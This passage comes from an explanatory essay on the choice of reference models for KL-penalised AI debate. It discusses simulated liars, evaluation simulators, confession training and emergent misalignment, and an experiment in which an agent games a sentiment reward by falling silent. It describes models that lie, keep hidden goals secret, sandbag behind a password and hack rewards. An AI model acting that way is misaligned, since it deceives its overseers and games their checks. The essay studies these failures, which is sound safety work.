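After five sentences, the rest of the speech is practically free.

Another reference might make each claim false 5% of the time, independently of the others. Making 20 false claims in a speech then adds 20 times 3.0, or 60 nats, of divergence from the reference. If the simulated liar lies in every claim, both references have the same lie rate, but the one with independent lies discourages lying much more. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the 20 independent lies would have to earn over 6 more reward than the truth to be worthwhile, which is impossible when the judge's rewards run from 0 to 1. With the other reference, becoming the liar breaks even at a reward advantage of 0.3. In a game like the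 one Kenton and colleagues ran, winning three more of the judge's eight votes would be enough.

Real models presumably fall between these cases, and the liar's 5% might be divided among many characters. If the most convincing of them has only one hundredth of that share, becoming that character requires a divergence of up to 7.6 nats from the reference. This deters lying more, but a lie that turns a certain loss into a certain win still offsets 10 nats at the same penalty strength. A tester should therefore check whether a reference's lies cluster in particular answers, because the average lie rate per claim would not show this.

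### A truthful speaker

The same structure could favour honesty if a model has also learned to simulate a truthful speaker on any subject. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn something like this, which they call a truthful persona. No single source is right about everything, but sources that are often right may share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can use these features to group the sources together and apply what it has learned about one to another.

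Their first experiments used the TruthfulQA questions and Alpaca, a model that had already had some instruction fine-tuning. They trained probes to predict from the model's internal activity, before it began answering, whether its answer would be true. The best probes reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 65%. This is only somewhat better than guessing, but it suggests that something in the question, perhaps its style or a false assumption, already inclines the model to answer as one kind of speaker.

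They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers true before fine-tuning and 74% after, while human raters gave 32% and 58%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the automated figure to 10%. The training questions were unrelated to the test questions, so the model could hardly have learned the missing facts from them. It had more probably learned which kind of speaker to imitate. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia did not help, and training on a fifth of the true answers worked about as well as training on all of them.

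This is better evidence than the TruthfulQA prompts that a model can repeat a falsehood while having the truth available. But as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model could do well just by learning to say no. On a separate set of common misconceptions, true answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on made-up arithmetic to find out where a truthful persona comes from. Each operator had one meaning defined as true and another defined as false. Under the false meaning of addition, for example, 3 and 2 might give 1. Each equation began with the name of the agent that produced it. In one version of the data, some agents used the true meanings at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent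 was truthful about some operators and not others, with little overlap between agents.

The models were then tested on a new agent whose equations covered only three of the four operators. If the data contained a group of generally truthful agents, and the new agent had been truthful on all three operators, the models gave true answers when answering as that agent on the fourth. Without such a group, they gave false answers, because the new agent most resembled one that was wrong about the fourth operator. So the models generalised truthfulness only when truthful agents had something in common.

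Further probes showed that the small models represented both the true and the false answer before giving either. Across agents, the probes recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96% of the time, whichever the model was going to give. If large language models work the same way, changing the speaker changes which answer the model gives but not what it knows. This agrees with Sturgeon and colleagues' findings from prompting models to play historical figures. It also means that when a model presents a simulated speaker's falsehood as its own answer, that can be a lie in the full sense, because the model also had the true answer.

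### The case for the pretrained model

The best reason to anchor to a pretrained model is that nobody has trained it to win approval. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which a user announces a coin flip that will decide the assistant's next task. Heads means a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, such as a problem about dice, and tails means one it dislikes, such as planning to poison a water supply. When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its pretrained version showed no such preference. Later training had therefore made the model tend to skew its predictions towards outcomes it preferred, a bias that a developer does not want in a reference model.

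This advantage is smaller than it was for GPT-3. Recent pretraining data includes text by and about earlier chatbots, and Marks and colleagues note that this seems to influence how newer assistants behave. Many of those chatbots had been through approval training, so a pretrained model can imitate their habits just as it imitates human superstitions.

Pretrained models also have a reputation for being well calibrated. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often it was right, and that later training made the match worse. Pretraining should produce this calibration, because the best predictor of text is calibrated about what comes next. The answers given in exam papers are usually correct, so on such questions being calibrated about the text amounts to being calibrated about the facts.

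On other subjects, an accurate prediction of what people write can differ from the truth. If 70% of the people who write about cracking your knuckles say that it causes arthritis, a perfect predictor of their writing gives that false claim a probability of 70%. Kang and colleagues compared seven open pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions on five collections of dialogue. The pretrained versions gave real human replies about the same likelihood as their own, whereas the fine-tuned versions gave their own much higher likelihoods. Kang and colleagues call pretrained models well calibrated on this basis, by which they mean that the models match how people write. A model calibrated in this way would reproduce human errors and lies as often as they occur in human writing.

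A developer can use a prompt to make an honest speaker more likely, but in the mixture example the KL penalty for becoming the liar stays small. Prompts can have a large effect. In TruthfulQA, the same model gave between 12.5% and 58.1% true answers depending on the prompt. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, 20 examples of true answers in the prompt made Alpaca substantially more truthful, though 10 did not. In the mixture example, suppose a careful introduction is 100 times as likely to come before the honest speaker's text as before the liar's. The liar's share then falls from 5% to about 0.05%, and the penalty for becoming the liar rises from 3.0 to about 7.6 nats. That single penalty covers every subject on which the liar might have spoken.

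But the model may not stay in the chosen character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B, a fine-tuned model, drifted away from its assistant character as it talked to a simulated user in distress. A pretrained model has not been trained to stay in one character, and in a debate the context soon fills up with an opponent's accusations. How the developer describes the character matters too. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small fine-tuned models play 275 characters, and in nine of the models the more agreeable characters agreed more with users' opinions. The study tested agreement with opinions rather than facts, but its results suggest that a developer should ask for a careful speaker and not just a pleasant one.

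### A question that no expert can answer

Prompting a pretrained model to simulate a careful speaker works best when careful speakers know the answer, but oversight games are for questions where they may not. Suppose a model pretrained on thousands of chemistry papers has picked up a pattern in them that no chemist has noticed, and the pattern implies that a new compound is toxic. A developer writes a prompt in which a careful toxicologist answers questions, and asks about the compound.

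The best prediction is that a careful toxicologist would write that nobody has tested it. That answer is honest coming from her, but it isn't the model's best guess, because the model has information she lacks. Anchoring to this reference would favour a debater that reports human ignorance over one that reports what the model has inferred.

Insisting on a definite answer can make matters worse. Suppose the prompt gives a careful expert 95% of the probability and an overconfident crank 5%. On an open question, the expert announces an answer once in a thousand times and the crank half the time. Given that the text does announce an answer, the speaker is the crank with a probability of

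$$\frac{0.05\times 0.5}{0.05\times 0.5+0.95\times 0.001}\approx 96\%.$$

The numbers are invented, but the effect is general. Most people who claim to have settled open questions are not careful, and a good predictor will have learned this. A debate usually requires each side to commit to an answer, so the format can cancel the prompt's effect.

It helps if an interviewer in the prompt asks for the expert's best guess, because careful people do answer such requests. But the model then predicts the expert's guess, so if toxicologists share a mistaken view about this family of compounds, a good simulation of a toxicologist will reproduce it.

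Joshi and colleagues' results do not solve this problem. They define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept, and they don't expect truthfulness to generalise to contexts where the training data contains no true statements. Their arithmetic experiment fits this limit. The new agent's equations left out the fourth operator, but other truthful agents had used it, so the model had seen true answers to copy.

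The developer could instead write the prompt as a future review article that reports how the tests on the compound turned out. Predicting that article does depend on the model's own assessment of the compound, because a real review would report what the tests found. But training data never contains real articles from the future, though it does contain fiction and forgeries with future dates. The model might also predict an article written by another AI system. This particularly worried Hubinger and colleagues, because that system may have bad aims and the developer may not realise that the model is predicting its output.

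The objection is weaker where a known method would settle the question but nobody has applied it yet. Marks and colleagues point out that a model has to learn how to multiply to predict the worked solution to a multiplication. A careful mathematician usually gets a long calculation right, so a model that predicts her work accurately usually will too, even if nobody has done that calculation before. Some research problems that developers have in mind for debate may be of this kind, but questions that need a new idea or a new kind of evidence are not.

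A developer can test a pretrained model on this point with questions that were open when its training data ended and that researchers have since settled. If a careful-speaker prompt mostly produces "nobody knows", while other prompts or the model's internal activity predict the results better than chance, the speaker is leaving out something the model has learned. The test is biased in the model's favour because researchers tend to settle easier questions first.

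## Supervised references: honest demonstrations and tasks nobody can check

A pretrained model may answer a debate prompt as a liar would, or as a careful expert who knows less than the model does. Developers can try to correct this by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations of honest answers, which makes it a supervised reference. This should work on questions like those in the demonstrations. But developers want oversight games for questions people can't answer, and people can't write and check demonstrations for those.

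### What a demonstration teaches

For demonstrations $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, each a question with an answer that people wrote or approved as honest, supervised fine-tuning looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\pi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

This formula leaves out the model's beliefs, which is a problem because an honest person writes what *she* believes. Suppose a pharmacist writes that two drugs are safe to take together, while the model has picked up signs in the medical literature that they are not. A model that learns to repeat her honest demonstration is lying. The risk is lowest on questions that people know well, where the demonstrator and the model usually agree.

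Careless mistakes get into the reference too. A model that fits this formula perfectly gives answers in the same proportions as its training data. If demonstrators get some kind of question wrong 5% of the time at random, the model gives the wrong answer about 5% of the time, even when it is capable of answering correctly. That is far too often for anchoring, even in a game where lying has little advantage. Developers can ask several people to check each answer and drop any that the checkers disagree about. This removes mistakes, but probably also removes many of the hardest questions.

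### Two rules that fit the same labels

Even flawless demonstrations leave open which rule the model learns from them. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's labels. Suppose every label in the training set is right. The model could learn to report what is correct, or it could learn to report what the engineer would say:

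| Piece of code | Engineer's verdict | Model that reports what is correct | Model that reports what the engineer would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Crashes immediately | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Has a bug too subtle for the engineer | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

If the training set contains only the kinds of code in the first two rows, both models get every label right. They differ on subtle bugs, where a developer most needs the model's help. Friedl and colleagues call the model in the last column an *evaluation simulator* because it gives the answer its evaluator would accept instead of the answer it believes.

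Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced the general problem in 2021 as *eliciting latent knowledge*. They wanted a training method that gets an AI system to report what it knows, however training shapes its inner workings. They called the bad outcome a "human simulator".

Knowledge is latent in this sense if it is hidden from the person asking, who may lack the model's evidence or may have it but be unable to interpret it. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a drone's human operator receives the same laser distance readings as the drone's AI system but can't make out the shapes they describe. She therefore can't directly check the system's answers about those shapes, and training can't directly reward it for getting them right.

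### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about evaluation simulators. In both, the model earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. A supervised reference learns by imitation instead, but the choice of rules is similar, with the demonstrator in place of the evaluator.

Theorem 5.1 is about evaluators who make *learnable* mistakes. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $E$ the evaluator's verdict and $o$ everything the model observes. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, somewhere in training,

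$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E=y\mid o)\;\ne\;\arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid o).$$

The evaluator's most likely verdict can differ from the answer that is most likely true. Suppose the engineer approves 60 of every 100 pieces of code that contain a certain timing bug. A model that recognises the bug and reports it matches the engineer 40 times, while one that calls the code correct matches him 60 times, so a model trained to match him can learn his mistake. If he approved only 40 of the 100, at random, reporting the bug would match him more often. But if those 40 were all in long files, the model could learn to report the bug in short files and ignore it in long ones.

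The theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is in fact an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means that the agent earns as much reward as possible in every training situation. The proof has four steps:

1. The expected reward for an answer is the probability that the evaluator agrees with it, so the best policy is to give the evaluator's most likely verdict.
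2. Where the mistake is learnable, that verdict is not the answer most likely to be true.
3. An agent this capable has learned a nearly correct model of its environment, by the result of Richens and Everitt, so it knows which answer is most likely true.
4. Its answer therefore contradicts its own best guess, which makes it dishonest.

The conclusion sounds broader than what was proved. Friedl and colleagues call an agent dishonest if it gives even one dishonest answer, and their proof establishes dishonesty only on questions where the evaluator's mistakes are learnable. If such questions are rare, the model may rarely lie during training. The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation. A model that hasn't yet learned which bugs the engineer misses will not copy his mistakes, so longer training can make it less honest.

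In one respect, a supervised reference is worse than the theorem suggests. Fine-tuning teaches a model to give each answer about as often as it appears in the demonstrations, so if an engineer misses 40% of these bugs at random, the model learns to approve them about 40% of the time. The reward in the theorem would have taught it to report them all.

### When every training label is right

Removing the evaluator's mistakes from the training data does not guarantee honesty, according to Theorem 5.2. If the evaluator is always right during training but makes mistakes in some situation outside it, a training method that is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator.

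The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. In training, the same policies are best for both. An agent that perfectly pursues the evaluator's answer everywhere therefore earns full reward in training, so an indifferent method may produce it. Outside training, this agent gives the evaluator's answer even when it knows that answer is wrong. This is a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

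The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the training method is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two agents if it may produce either, "for all the developers know". An actual training run is probably not indifferent. It starts from a particular pretrained model and changes it gradually, so it will tend to produce whichever rule is easier to reach from there.

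Either rule could be the easier one to learn. A pretrained model that writes good code probably already represents whether code works. To simulate the engineer, it also has to learn what he overlooks, so honest reporting could be the simpler rule. But pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, and if its training data includes years of code reviews, simulating a reviewer may be very easy for it to learn.

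The definition counts the developers' ignorance of which rule training favours as indifference, so the theorem applies until somebody finds out. Its conclusion is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests, because it rules out certainty that a model will be honest but doesn't give a probability. A developer choosing a reference needs a low lie rate, and could accept a method that usually produces honest models if the failures could be recognised.

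Developers could also try to break the tie, for example by planting subtle bugs in working code, so that they know the right label even though the engineer would miss the bug. A model that simulates the engineer then gets these labels wrong. But a model could still fit all the labels by reporting what somebody who knew about the planted bugs would say, and it would give the same wrong answers as before on bugs that nobody planted or noticed. Friedl and colleagues limit their result to training that depends only on the model's behaviour, so it might not apply to methods that use the model's internal activity, including some that need no labels.

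### Learning from a weaker teacher

How models generalise in practice is an empirical question. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI by replacing the human supervisor with a small model. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the weakly supervised model recovered:

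$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{weakly supervised}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{trained on true labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the copy trained on true labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that perfectly simulated its supervisor would recover none of it.

The students were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and they nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student, but almost nothing when it was very small. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. That task is probably the closest of the three to judging arguments in a debate.

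Students showed clear signs of simulating their supervisors. In many cases, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can only happen if students copy some mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires the true labels, which developers would not have.

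Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term helped little or did harm when the student and supervisor were close in size, and no method they tried worked in every setting.

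Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. This seems to conflict with the prediction that more capable models become better simulators, but the mistakes of a small language model may be hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make simulating a human supervisor much easier. They also note that the pretraining data already contained human-level answers to the kinds of task they used. Knowledge that no human has may be harder to bring out.

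Later theoretical work supports a similar conclusion about when to stop training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's error, and finds that the main limits are the weak model's quality and training too closely on its labels. This suggests fine-tuning a supervised reference lightly. But a lightly fine-tuned model also keeps more of the tendency to imitate liars and cranks that the demonstrations were meant to remove.

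### Learning from easy questions

Burns and colleagues gave their student models wrong labels on ordinary questions. A careful developer would more likely have correct labels, but only for easy questions, as in Theorem 5.2. Studies conflict on how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard tests as training on hard data. In the same year, Sun and colleagues found that reward models carried over from easy tasks to hard ones more reliably than models trained to answer the questions.

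Kordi and colleagues thought that part of the disagreement came from relying on people to say which questions are hard. They instead used the records of thousands of language models on six datasets, and estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $b$ for each question, so that

$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

They then sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on each level separately, and tested them on the other levels. Training helped less as the gap between the training and test levels grew. When the gap was large, a fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than it had before fine-tuning.

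In a smaller test, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 problems whose underlying graphs had at most 14 nodes and edges in total, then tested them on larger, harder ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the harder problems, and GRPO, which rewards the model's own answers, did best. A developer could therefore make a reference by rewarding correct answers to questions that have an answer key. But this also teaches the model to seek a reward, and it doesn't determine which of the two rules the model learns.

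These experiments measure accuracy rather than honesty. A model that gets harder questions wrong may be unable to answer them, in which case it isn't lying. Questions that are hard for people are also not necessarily hard for models, and Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between the two kinds of difficulty on most datasets. A model might easily spot a bug that no engineer can find, and then poor generalisation to questions that are hard for models would matter less.

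A better test would train one copy of the model on junior engineers' labels, using only the code they judged correctly, and then ask it about bugs that they missed but senior engineers found. A second copy, trained on true labels for such bugs, would show what the model is able to find. If the first copy approves code with bugs that the second one catches, it has probably learned to simulate the juniors. Friedl and colleagues would like to see studies of how honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones.

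### Training models to confess

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained models directly for honesty and measured how far it generalized. They started from about 10,000 invented prompts that told the model to deceive users, such as one telling a car-repair assistant to play down serious faults. In half of the training examples, a user asks whether the assistant has deceptive instructions, and it says that it does. In the other half, the assistant first deceives the user, for example by calling a grinding brake normal, and then admits when asked that this was dishonest.

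Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the honest answers itself, with an added instruction to be honest. This avoids the pharmacist's problem because the demonstrations come from a model that has access to the facts it is hiding. But those facts were all in the prompt, where anyone could have checked them.

The researchers tested the method in five settings, without using any labels or demonstrations from those settings. They had chosen or built each setting so that a Claude model lied in it frequently. On average, fine-tuning raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, or to 65% with an honesty prompt. The results varied a lot:

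| Setting | What the model lies about | Honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | A fact that its role gives it a reason to deny | Near or above 80% |
| Harm Pressure | The answer to a question, when the user seems to want to do harm | Near or above 80% |
| Secret Side Constraint | A coded instruction that it is following | Near or above 80% |
| Password Lock | Mathematics problems, unless the prompt contains a password | 58% |
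| Auditing game | A trained-in habit of exploiting the biases of reward models | 36% |

The first four figures are for the best method in the study, and the last is for honesty fine-tuning. MASK is similar to part of the training data, so the high score on it is unsurprising. The high score for coded instructions is more encouraging, because the training data contained nothing similar. The model in the auditing game had to report on its own habits rather than on its prompt, and even asking it directly about hidden goals usually failed. Fine-tuning still worked much better than prompting, which got 10%.

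The remaining lie rate of 35% is far too high for anchoring, but the researchers selected these settings for lying. When Wang and colleagues ran their lie detectors on Claude Sonnet 3.7's replies to everyday requests, most of the detectors flagged around 5% of the replies. The researchers think this is plausibly close to the true rate, because their definition of lying includes any mistake that the model could recognise as a mistake.

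Some of the recorded lies may not be lies. Three of the five settings use models that the researchers had trained to say false things, and Cooney found that such models often don't show that they believe the opposite of what they say. The password-locked model is a doubtful case. When the researchers had it continue the conversation as the user, it called 77% of its wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones.

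Wang and colleagues also tried to give the model a separate "honest-only" mode, switched on by a marker in the prompt. If this had worked, a developer could have used that mode as the reference and let the trained model argue in the ordinary mode. But the model still sometimes lied in the honest mode, and training the honest mode made the ordinary mode more honest too.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a much simpler kind of confession. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two training examples from each, one where the assistant answers correctly and confirms it when asked, and one where it answers wrongly and then admits the mistake. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, then gave it long tasks with a hidden goal in its instructions, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal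 secret.

When the researchers asked about hidden goals afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and its false confession rate was 0% to 1%. Using its answers to detect hidden goals gave an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. Honesty spread a long way, from school questions to tasks of 20 to 150 turns.

Another experiment matters more for supervised references. Li and colleagues collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, so it apparently believed its mistakes. When the training data had the assistant truthfully disown answers it believed, the spread of honesty mostly disappeared. When the assistant's admissions instead matched the model's beliefs but were factually wrong, most of the effect returned.

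Correct labels therefore don't teach honesty if the model disagrees with them. This supports the worry about the pharmacist and suggests developers should train for honesty on questions where the model already believes the right answer, which are mostly easy ones. On hard questions, even a perfect answer key could teach the model to repeat the key instead of reporting its beliefs.

However, a model that confesses when asked is not necessarily honest beforehand. GPT-4.1 pursued its hidden goals about as successfully after the training as before it. The training data also taught the model to give false answers half the time, and the confessions generalized much less when Li and colleagues left that part out. The KL penalty compares speeches, so a reference that misleads the judge but would admit it later still pulls the trained model towards misleading speeches. Confession training suits an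 oversight game better if the rules let someone question the debater before the judge decides. Li and colleagues also suggest using the fine-tuned model only as an auditor, and in that role it detected hidden goals almost as well.

OpenAI has also trained its models to confess, using reinforcement learning with a separate reward for the confession. This method has the same problem with evaluators, because whoever scores the confession has to know whether it is true.

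Not every form of honesty training generalises this well. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained models to recognise lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors were barely better than models that were only instructed to look for lies, and larger instructed models often beat them. Recognising lies is a different task from telling the truth, but here too, labels from one setting were of little use in another.

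### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning can also spread bad behavior beyond the training task. Betley and colleagues reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. A few bad demonstrations on one subject could therefore make a supervised reference less honest on others.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that a small share of misaligned fine-tuning data can make a model less honest. When 1% of the samples in an otherwise ordinary fine-tuning set were misaligned, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the original model's and more than 30% lower than that of a model fine-tuned on clean data. Llama 3.1 8B was much less sensitive. Its rate of deception showed no clear increase until 30% of the data was misaligned, when it rose from 25.7% to 30.6%. A share of bad data that doesn't harm one model may therefore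 harm another.

The converse also seems to hold, though less completely, in Li and colleagues' work on confessions and Joshi and colleagues' work on training with true answers. The persona account would explain both directions the same way.

This makes debate demonstrations risky. A developer who wants the reference to argue well for an assigned side may include some forceful speeches for false answers. If those speeches distort the facts, they could easily make up more than 1% of the data, and the model may become less honest in its other roles too. Speeches that use only claims the model believes should be less risky, but someone has to check those claims before training.

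## Why staying close to an imitator is not staying close to the honest policy

Suppose the people who write the demonstrations never lie, and the model agrees with all of their answers. The reference still approximates those people from a limited number of examples, so it assigns some probability to answers they would never give. Cohen and colleagues prove that a reward-seeking model anchored to this reference can exploit the difference, and that more demonstrations do little to prevent it.

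### Distances that do not add up

The KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. Cohen and colleagues show that two policies can both have a tiny divergence from the same reference while the divergence of one from the other is infinite.

Suppose a demonstrator $\tau$ never lies on some question, and the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that imitates her lies 1% of the time. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is

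$$\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\frac{1}{0.99}\approx 0.01\text{ nats}.$$

Supervised fine-tuning makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small because it raises the probability of the demonstrations. A trained model identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, so it incurs no penalty. But KL(trained model ‖ demonstrator) is infinite, because the model sometimes gives an answer that the demonstrator never gives.

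The problem remains if the demonstrator lies very occasionally. Suppose she lies once in a billion answers:

| Trained model lies | Its divergence from the imitator | Its divergence from the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 50% of the time | 1.6 nats | 9.7 nats |
| Always | 4.6 nats | 20.7 nats |

If the extra reward for lying is ten times the penalty strength, a model anchored to the demonstrator lies about 22 times in a million, while one anchored to the imitator lies 99.6% of the time.

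The two divergences differ by a term that the penalty leaves out:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\tau(y)}.$$

The last term is large when the trained model often gives answers that are much more likely under the imitator than under the demonstrator. Fine-tuning makes the imitator's probabilities accurate for answers the demonstrator tends to give. Reward then moves the trained model towards other answers, for which the imitator's probabilities may be badly wrong.

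Training the imitator to minimize the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\tau)$, would heavily penalize it for any answer the demonstrator never gives. But this requires knowing how likely she was to give answers she did not write down. Her demonstrations are only samples, and nobody can look up a person's probabilities. If the demonstrator were a model, developers could look them up, but then they could anchor to that model directly.

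A different measure of distance would not help either. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. They prove that under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximise reward become more likely, even when the reference is the demonstrator herself. If a lie earns the most reward and the limit is 0.05, a model can lie 5% of the time even if she never lies. Any finite limit on the model's KL divergence from her would rule out lying in that case.

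### What a cautious imitator cannot rule out

More training data would lower a 1% lie rate on familiar kinds of question, but it helps slowly. Suppose an imitator starts out treating every lie rate for the demonstrator as equally likely, and then sees $n$ honest answers and no lies. By Laplace's rule of succession, it should expect the next answer to be a lie with probability $1/(n+2)$. Going from 98 demonstrations to a million lowers this from 1% to about one in a million, which adds only 9.2 nats to how far a model that always lies diverges from the imitator.

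In new situations, more data may hardly help. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The imitator raises the weight of programs that predict the demonstrator well, and its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, needs more computation than any real machine could do.

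For any program that has predicted the demonstrator well, there is a longer program that makes the same predictions until a certain event happens, then stops imitating her and does whatever earns the most reward. No amount of data from before the event can favour one program over the other. The longer program starts with less weight only because of its length, and its weight stays the same fraction of the original's until the event happens.

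The same goes for every program the imitator considers. If the added instruction takes $\Delta$ bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight when the event first happens. A model that adopts this policy then has a divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats per bit, for everything it does afterwards. As with the simulated liar, it pays once. The length of the instruction is

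$$\Delta=K(E)+K(U)+K(v\xi)+d,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for a task. The first term is for recognising the event and the second for computing the reward. The third is for a number that combines the reward to aim for with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for planning. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula.

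More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. The benefit is very small, because some simple event always lies ahead. For example, reaching the billionth step is a simple event, since a billion takes few symbols to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent with a limit on its total divergence can also imitate its reference until such an event occurs, leaving all of its permitted divergence for afterwards.

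This second result is less worrying for a short training run, because the next very simple event may be extremely far away. But developers want to use oversight games for new questions, so unprecedented events, such as the first debate about a compound that nobody has tested, will be common.

The size of the bound is a better reason for doubt. In a debate with a penalty strength of 0.1, winning offsets at most 10 nats, or about 14 bits of program length. Cohen and colleagues describe $d$ as small, but it includes a search procedure and Bayes' rule, which surely take more than 14 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anchoring would fail in a single such debate. It applies more strongly to an agent that collects reward over a long period.

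However, the theorem gives only an upper limit on how far a policy must move from the reference to make the switch. A real reference may already have learned a rule that makes this distance much smaller, such as answering as an evaluation simulator would. Honest demonstrations on easy questions don't rule that out. Researchers can test whether simple conduct is this close to real reference models.

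### The teacher that fell silent

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model from Mistral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Unmodified Mixtral played the student and also served as the teacher's reference model. After each student reply, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment model rated the reply. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

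The researchers first tried a constant penalty but could not find a strength that worked. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned much. They instead built a network whose total divergence over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats. They trained four agents with the smaller limit and three with the larger, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

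The trained teachers mostly said nothing. When the student also said nothing, the sentiment model scored the empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so a teacher could collect many of these rewards. The teacher with a budget of 20 nats also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this, or for silencing the student every time, but the teacher with that budget still used almost all of it to move the conversation towards silence.

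The teacher used most of its divergence budget in its first few replies, after which staying silent added little divergence. Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A small divergence per token is therefore little reassurance, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at the total divergence.

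When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the 10-nat teacher better than the unmodified model in 15.3% of comparisons, and the 20-nat teacher better in 11.3%. It rated the 20-nat teacher's behaviour more complex or unpredictable in only 4.0% of comparisons.

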